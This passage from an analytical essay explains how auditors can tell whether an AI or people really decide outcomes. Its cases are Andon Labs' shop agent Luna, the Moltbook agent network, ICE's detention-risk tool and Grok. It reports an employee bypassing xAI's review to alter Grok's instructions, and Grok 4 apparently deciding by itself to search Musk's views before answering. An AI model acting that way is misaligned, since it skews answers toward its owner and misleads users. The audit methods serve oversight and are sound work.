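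If the staff had accepted Luna's first answer, a formal warning, the worker would have kept the job, at least for a while. How far Luna determined the outcome therefore depends on what further guidance the staff gave. If they only pointed out a clause that Luna had missed, Luna may have reached its final recommendation by applying its own policy. If they told Luna that a warning was too weak, the recommendation was largely theirs. Andon Labs could test this by restoring Luna's memory from before the guidance and running Luna many times, with and without those messages.

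The staff also decided when to raise the question. The Next Web observes that every important decision Luna had made until then followed a human prompt. This fits poorly with Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim that the company's AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News that it refers major decisions to people for approval. A model's description of its own role is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the company's account.

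The evidence is stronger that Luna made the hiring decisions. It advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and made some offers after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students because they had no retail experience. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and so had formal authority over their contracts, but none of these accounts mentions its staff choosing between candidates.

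### Payroll, working hours and load tests

Andon Labs volunteered its account. When a company is less open, an auditor can compare how many people it pays with how much work it says they do.

Suppose a company says that AI completes 95% of its 10,000 purchases a day. People then complete the other 500. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours, or six people working seven-hour shifts. If the company pays 200 contractors for such shifts, they have time to complete 16,800 purchases a day, more than the total. The contractors might be answering customers' emails or labelling training data instead, so an auditor also needs their instructions and a sample of their activity logs. Contractors are often on another firm's payroll, so supplier invoices are more useful than the company's staff list. Outsiders can look for job advertisements and talk to former workers.

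Response times are more useful for ruling out a human operator than for detecting one. Nobody can type a full address and card number in two seconds, so a purchase completed that quickly was almost certainly automatic. A purchase that took four minutes could have been made by a person or a slow AI agent, and a company can also delay its replies on purpose.

Comparing response times with a particular place's working calendar is more informative. If a service for American shoppers slows down on Philippine public holidays, people in the Philippines are probably doing some of the work. The auditor should compare days with similar numbers of orders, because any service may slow down when it is busy. A call centre fully staffed around the clock would show few such slowdowns.

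In a load test, the auditor sends many requests at once. Twenty workers who need three minutes per task can finish 400 tasks an hour, so if 1,000 requests arrive together, the last reply will come two and a half hours later. A fixed number of servers could produce the same limit, but a company can usually rent more servers in minutes, whereas recruiting and training workers takes days or weeks. The auditor can also repeat the test when most of the suspected workers would be asleep. If the limit then falls from 400 to 100 tasks an hour, a shortage of servers is an unlikely explanation.

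A load test can disrupt a service for real customers, so the auditor should get the company's permission. An investor can make the test a condition of funding. Busy periods such as sales provide a similar test without extra requests. Nate's founder allegedly ordered the bots during the holiday rush.

### Posting times on Moltbook

Researchers have also used timing to look for people behind AI agents that post in public. Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity. But their owners could tell them what to write, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. Moltbook had no safeguard comparable to the secure hardware that TEE_HEE's developers had used to lock themselves out of TEE_HEE's account.

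*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the timing of posts to separate the agents' activity from their owners'. OpenClaw, the open-source program that runs the agents, wakes each agent on a schedule, which for Moltbook was initially every four hours or more. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post, and goes dormant until the next cycle. An owner can also tell the agent to post at any moment. Li reasoned that agents left alone would post at regular intervals and that owners' instructions would make the intervals irregular.

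Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from the mean. Here are two accounts with five posts each, and so four intervals:

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between posts | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 |
| Mean | 4 | 4 |
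| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 5.78 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.18 | 1.44 |

Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting, one above 1 as a sign of human influence, and anything in between as mixed. Account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had the five posts needed for this classification. Of these, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were mixed.

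### Why irregular posts need not come from people

An agent that wakes every four hours does not have to post every time. If it posts after a random half of its wake-ups, its coefficient will be about 0.71, so Li's method puts it in the mixed group even if its owner never intervenes. The coefficient for an agent that posts with probability *p* at each wake-up is √(1 − *p*), which falls below 0.5 only if *p* is greater than 0.75.

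The schedule also changed during Li's study. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between wake-ups dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Suppose an agent posts at every wake-up, with ten four-hour intervals before the change and 40 half-hour intervals after it. The coefficient of variation of its intervals is 1.17, so Li's method would attribute human influence to an agent that followed its schedule exactly.

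Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to 100 of the most active agents and drew the opposite conclusion. They found 99 of them irregular and took this as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts followed by long pauses. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, while Li used only posts. Still, an agent can act at irregular intervals without a person operating it.

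AI agents also differ from one another in their timing. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded the requests that several agents sent while using websites. The intervals between requests varied most for ChatGPT, while Gemini worked slowly but at an even pace. An auditor who has studied only Gemini might mistake ChatGPT's timing for a person's.

Regular timing does not prove that an agent chose what to write, either. An owner can tell an agent once to praise a cryptocurrency at every wake-up, and it will do so on schedule. Li found that many posts used the phrase "my human", which appeared in Moltbook's suggestions to agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that posts per day fell by 48% when Moltbook later rewrote its instructions and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Much of the seemingly spontaneous activity therefore depended on a file that people at Moltbook could edit.

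If the timing measure detects human influence, other evidence should support it. In Li's final analysis, signs in the posts' content, such as promotional language, had no significant association with timing (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li suggests that content and timing capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but then the content cannot confirm what the timing appears to show.

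Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, including the religion and the talk of consciousness, to the first accounts that posted about them. Three of these accounts were irregular, one was mixed and two had too few posts to classify. None was clearly autonomous, which Li treats as important evidence that people started the phenomena. But only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts were autonomous, so four picked at random would have about a 51% chance of including no autonomous account.

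### The shutdown as a test

Li's main check on the method was an accidental experiment. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security flaw came to light and returned on 3 February. All the agents' login tokens had been reset, so their owners had to reconnect them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first, as one would expect if the timing measure works.

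The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the study's final figure for irregular accounts is 54.8%. The 36.9% matches the figure for a smaller set of 7,807 accounts, which needed only three posts each to be included. Using the final figure reduces the gap from 51 percentage points to 33.

The shutdown may also have made regular accounts look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown might have nine intervals of four hours and one of 44. The mean would be 8 hours and the standard deviation 12, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.5. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times given are about 68 hours apart, which would raise the coefficient to 1.85. Li describes excluding only intervals shorter than a second, which would leave the long gap in. Accounts that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would be especially likely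 to have such a gap. Recalculating the figures using only posts from before the shutdown would remove this problem.

Even without these errors, the result would be hard to interpret. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return suggests that the owner was attentive, but not necessarily that the owner wrote the posts. Elsewhere, Li says that scheduled agents resumed before human operators returned, which contradicts the conclusion from the first six hours. Li's evidence is that the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li acknowledges having no posts whose origin was known, and warns that errors may remain because the study was rushed.

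The study has stronger evidence about four unusually busy accounts, which wrote 32% of the comments in its initial dataset, almost all on a single day. On the 877 posts where more than one of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Four unrelated agents would be very unlikely to comment so close together on hundreds of posts, so the accounts probably shared an operator or a script. This indicates that someone coordinated them, though not that a person wrote the comments.

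Researchers could test the timing method by running 100 agents, leaving 50 on a schedule and telling the other 50 when to post, then checking how often the method classifies each kind correctly. Moltbook could provide better evidence by recording whether the schedule or an owner's message triggered each post, although it would also need to record the owner's standing instructions.

### Telling human help from a human decision

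A system can need people without leaving its decisions to them. An owner who reconnects an agent after a shutdown keeps it running, and a shop worker who unpacks the books Luna ordered carries out its choice. To find out whether such a person also decides anything, an auditor can ask what would happen if someone else did the job. The shop would sell the same stock whoever unpacked the books, but the worker who was late might have kept the job if a different manager at Andon Labs had handled the lateness.

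The number of cases in which people help is a poor guide to how much they decide. Suppose a lender says that its loan service is "80% autonomous" because people see only 2,000 of its 10,000 applications a month. A more detailed disclosure might look like this:

| Applications per month | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| A person saw the software's answer before it took effect | 100 | 1,900 |
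| A person changed the software's answer | 10 | 600 |

The 80% figure is correct, but people reviewed 95% of the refusals before they took effect. In 600 cases, or 30% of all refusals, they turned down someone the software would have approved. An applicant told that "the AI" refused her therefore has good reason to ask whether a person made the decision.

The lender should also publish how many hours its staff and contractors spent on applications, so that others can check whether the table is plausible. If each of the 2,000 reviews took ten minutes, they required about 333 hours. If the lender paid for 5,000 hours, its table probably leaves out a lot of human work. The lender should also explain what the reviewers could change and who wrote their instructions. It should keep its definitions the same from month to month, because otherwise it could improve its figures by reclassifying ordinary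 reviews as "edge cases" or technical support.

A short label on each decision would help. A refusal letter could state that software refused the application and nobody reviewed it, or that a named team changed the software's answer. An outside auditor would have to compare a sample of these labels with the logs and contractor invoices, because a company that hides its workers can also mislabel its letters. Companies may object that the number of applications decided by people is a trade secret, but that number reveals almost nothing about how the software works.

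## When people fix the AI's answer in advance

Even without hidden staff, a company can leave its AI nothing to decide. If somebody has removed "grant" from the answers a benefits program can return, the program itself still produces every "refuse", so its logs and proofs of inference are genuine. To find out who settled the outcome, an investigator has to examine the settings and the people who can change them.

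### A risk score that could not recommend release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport and often has to decide whether to hold them until their cases end. Since 2013 its officers nationwide have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. It combines database records with interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, then recommends whether to hold them. At first it could recommend release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release) or detention without bond, or it could leave the choice to a supervisor. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case.

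Evans and Koulish obtained the program's method through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and were the first to publish it, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) counts 19 changes to the rules between 2012 and 2016. ICE explained in a memo that the changes of January 2014 would bring the recommendations closer to the agency's priorities and to its officers' actual decisions, so that supervisors would override the tool less often. A drop in overrides after such a change doesn't show that officers have started to follow the tool, because ICE had adjusted its recommendations to fit the decisions officers were already making.

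Under the rules of February 2015, anyone who had entered the country without permission after January 2014 received 14 points towards the risk of absconding, and 9 points counted as high. Only five facts could lower the total, each by one point: living with close family, six months at the same address, military service, a spouse or child who was a US citizen or lived locally, and owning property. Someone with all five still had 9 points, so the people who wrote the rules had already decided that every such entrant would be rated high risk and recommended for detention without bond.

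ICE stopped the tool from recommending bond in 2015 and stopped it from recommending release in June 2017. *Petitioners' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020), filed for detained immigrants in New York, cites the email that informed field offices of the second change and stated that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's executive orders on immigration. ICE apparently changed the scoring too, giving 14 points to everyone who had entered without inspection, whatever the date. A man who entered that way in 2005 would have had 0 points for it on 5 June and 14 after the change.

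The Intercept (2020) likened the tool to a stopped clock, and Quartz reported in the headline of *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* that it recommended detention 100% of the time. That figure is slightly too high, because the tool could still refer a case to a supervisor. ICE told VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* in 2018 that the tool could also still recommend bond, but the agency's own data indicate that this option had disappeared about three years earlier.

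### Detention in New York before and after the change

In 2020 detained immigrants sued ICE, alleging that its New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody. Their expert analysed ICE's records, which included these figures for people whom the tool itself rated low on both risks:

| Outcome | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
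| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

ICE denied having such a policy, arguing that its staff considered each person individually and that decisions remained "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". It also pointed out that the tool now referred more cases to supervisors and that officers departed from its advice more often. In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that none of this explained why detention had risen so steeply. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

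The figures are strong evidence that something other than individual risk drove the outcomes, but weaker evidence that the tool's advice was responsible. ICE staff already had instructions, in a February 2017 memo, to grant release "sparingly", so officers might have detained the same people even if nobody had changed the software. Releases had also begun to fall earlier. About 40% of all those arrested in New York got release or bond in 2013 and 2014, but the average for the whole period up to June 2017 was about 29%.

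National data also suggest that officers detained people even without a recommendation from the tool to do so. Koulish and Evans calculate that between January 2014 and February 2015 the rules should have recommended release for more than 17% of people, yet ICE released only 8%. Laws that make detention mandatory account for part of the gap, and officers' overrides for the rest. HSToday reports that a government inspection found officers had not run the tool for 79,977 of the 244,376 people they detained in the 2023 fiscal year, so its advice cannot have caused those detentions.

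Most likely, the agency's policy and its officers' preferences had effective authority, and the tool supplied a recommendation that agreed with them. An auditor could estimate how much the recommendation added by comparing field offices. In 2023 the New York and Newark offices ran the tool on everyone they detained, while Denver ran it on about a quarter. If similar people had similar chances of release at all three offices, the tool made little difference.

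Requiring officers to document their reasoning did not restore earlier practice. After the judge's order, the New York office introduced a worksheet for each decision. An ICE official testified in November 2020 that the office had changed nothing else and still considered the modified tool's recommendation. *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (The Bronx Defenders, 2022) reports that ICE agreed in 2022 to consider release in every case and to record each assessment. Newsday reports that over roughly the next three years, 0.8% of cases ended in release and 0.4% in a bond offer. In August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement.

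### Grok's altered instructions

The operator of a language model can change the model's answers by editing a few lines of its written instructions. In 2025 this happened repeatedly to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users who inspected Grok's instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the line without asking and that the company had removed it.

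On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got a reply about the same subject. A question about baseball also led to South Africa, so the topic must have come from somewhere other than the questions. Comparing replies in this way can't show whether the cause was an added instruction, retraining or a fault. The next day, xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and changed Grok's instructions to require a specific response on a political topic.

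As with the two judges' letters, xAI's embarrassing admission that an employee changed Grok's instructions is more credible than its excuse that the change was "unauthorized". xAI did not name the employee, and outsiders would need the access logs to check that claim. The company also began publishing Grok's instructions, which lets anyone compare versions but does not prove that Grok uses the published text.

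In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI traced this to a software change that had fed it unwanted instructions for 16 hours. The company said it had found the responsible lines through experiments, including ablations, in which engineers remove part of a system and check whether the behaviour stops. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". These experiments were a counterfactual audit of the instructions, though xAI did not publish how often each version produced such posts. In May somebody had chosen the subject of Grok's replies, whereas the July instructions set a tone, and there is no sign that anyone had chosen the content.

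Someone who reads an AI's instructions can also miss its owner's influence. That same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison found nothing in its instructions that told it to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as the company's product, it should look up what the company or Musk had said.

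### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes how people can use a technical process to avoid answering for their own choices. Roughly, someone launders her agency if she has power over an outcome and is responsible for it, uses a process to help produce it, credits that process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, and thereby obscures her own responsibility. This shields the people who chose the system from blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator takes the blame for the system.

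One of their examples is Houston's school district, which rated teachers using scores from a private company's software and could end their contracts if their scores were low. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed their claim that the procedure was unfair to go to trial. The district had chosen to buy the scores and attach consequences to them. A teacher who asked why she was losing her job could be given a number, but not an explanation from anyone who had judged her teaching.

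An office can delegate work to a machine without laundering. Suppose a benefits office tells claimants that its managers set the income limit at €1,500, that a program compares each income with it, and that a named manager handles objections to the limit. Another office delegates the same task to the same program, with the same limit, but writes only that "an objective assessment found you ineligible". A claimant who thinks the limit is too low can find the person who chose it in the first office but not in the second.

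ICE's tool only partly fits the idea. The term "risk classification" suggests that the output reflects the individual, even though policy had fixed it for many people. But ICE told its field offices about the change, and the Department of Homeland Security publicly linked it to an executive order. In court, ICE attributed the decisions to its officers, not the software. The label was more likely to mislead a detainee or a member of the public than an officer who had read the email.

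### Whether the people who write the rules make the decisions

General criteria arguably leave a particular case open until someone or something applies them. The ICO takes a similar position, in that it does not count design work as human involvement in a decision. The opposing view is that whoever writes the criteria always decides and the AI only applies them. On that view, ICE's staff made the decisions when they chose the 14 points.

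One way to test these views is to ask whether the person who wrote the criteria could have stated the outcome from the facts of a case, without running the system.

A manager who sets a fixed income limit of €1,500 has already decided to refuse a claimant who earns €1,600, provided the data are correct. The program only compares the two numbers. But if it reaches €1,600 by counting the claimant's March earnings twice, nobody chose to refuse that claimant.

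A weighted score is harder to classify. Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 possible combinations, and the people who set the weights may have discussed only three. They could calculate any claimant's result by hand, but for a claimant with an unusual mix of facts, nobody settled the outcome before the program added up her points. For other claimants, a single weight may outweigh everything else, as the 14 points did. The people who set the weights may therefore have fixed the outcome in advance for some claimants but not for others. To find out which group a claimant is in, an auditor can give her every favourable point available and check whether the result changes.

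Suppose an office tells a language model to "give hardship payments to the families in greatest need". The person who wrote that instruction cannot say which of two families will be paid, because the model has to work out whether a broken boiler matters more than rent arrears. It is therefore more accurate to say that the model decides, although the vendor's training may have shaped its idea of need. If a manager adds "never pay families with savings", she has decided those families' cases herself, assuming the model obeys.

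Managers who adopt an unpredictable system have chosen to let it decide and remain responsible for the results, as a defender of the first view could reply. But they can be responsible without making the decisions themselves, just as a manager who appoints a careless official is responsible for the appointment even though the official refuses the claim.

The ICO's position concerns whether a person considered the individual case, so it is compatible with human control over the outcome. The people who removed "release" controlled what the tool could recommend for every detainee, but they had not considered any of them individually. Similarly, if a claimant asks whether anybody read her file, the office doesn't answer her by saying that people set the policy.

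### Auditing the settings

An auditor who suspects that someone has fixed an AI's answers can take these steps:

1. List everyone who can change the instructions, weights, thresholds and permitted answers, including the vendor's staff. Compare the list with the log of changes. At ICE, the office that oversaw the risk tool closed in January 2017, five months before the tool lost its "release" option, and inspectors found in 2024 that nobody had taken over its role.
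2. Compare successive versions line by line. A missing answer is easier to overlook than an altered number.
3. Rerun past cases under the earlier and later settings, changing one setting at a time.
4. Change the facts in some of the files, including to the best and worst possible case, and check whether the output varies at all.

Suppose the benefits office made two changes to its program in May. It raised the penalty for a missing payslip, and it removed "grant", so that claims which would have received this advice now go to a supervisor under "refer". The auditor takes 1,000 claims from before the change and runs them four times:

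| Settings | Grant | Refer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old penalty, "grant" available | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| New penalty, "grant" available | 450 | 200 | 350 |
| Old penalty, "grant" removed | 0 | 800 | 200 |
| New penalty, "grant" removed | 0 | 650 | 350 |

The claims are the same in every row, so only the settings can explain the differences. If the new penalty moved 150 claims straight from "grant" to "refuse", the two changes together altered the advice on 600 claims, of which 150 now get "refuse" and 450 get "refer". An auditor who compared only the first and last rows would not know which change caused the extra refusals. With a language model, each version needs several runs per claim.

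The auditor then adds the missing payslip to the 150 newly refused claims, and all of them change to "refer", so the facts still affect the advice. But when she invents a claimant with no income, no savings and every document in order, the program again returns "refer". Someone has removed "grant" as a possible answer, so no set of facts can produce it, though the program still chooses between the other two.

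These steps establish who determined the advice, though theoretical work shows that outside testing cannot always rule out hidden control. Separately, to investigate whether the advice then changed the officials' decisions, the auditor can treat the May update as a natural experiment.

If an office sets the AI to give the same advice on every claim, its later records become almost useless for measuring influence. Suppose every claim is marked "refuse" and officials refuse 90% of them. Nobody can calculate a flip rate, because there are no claims marked "grant" for comparison. Under Douer and Meyer's formula, the officials would even be credited with 100% of the information behind the decisions, because advice that never varies cannot help to predict which claims they will refuse. The auditor would have to use decisions from before the change, or have the office restore the old settings for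 a random sample of new claims.
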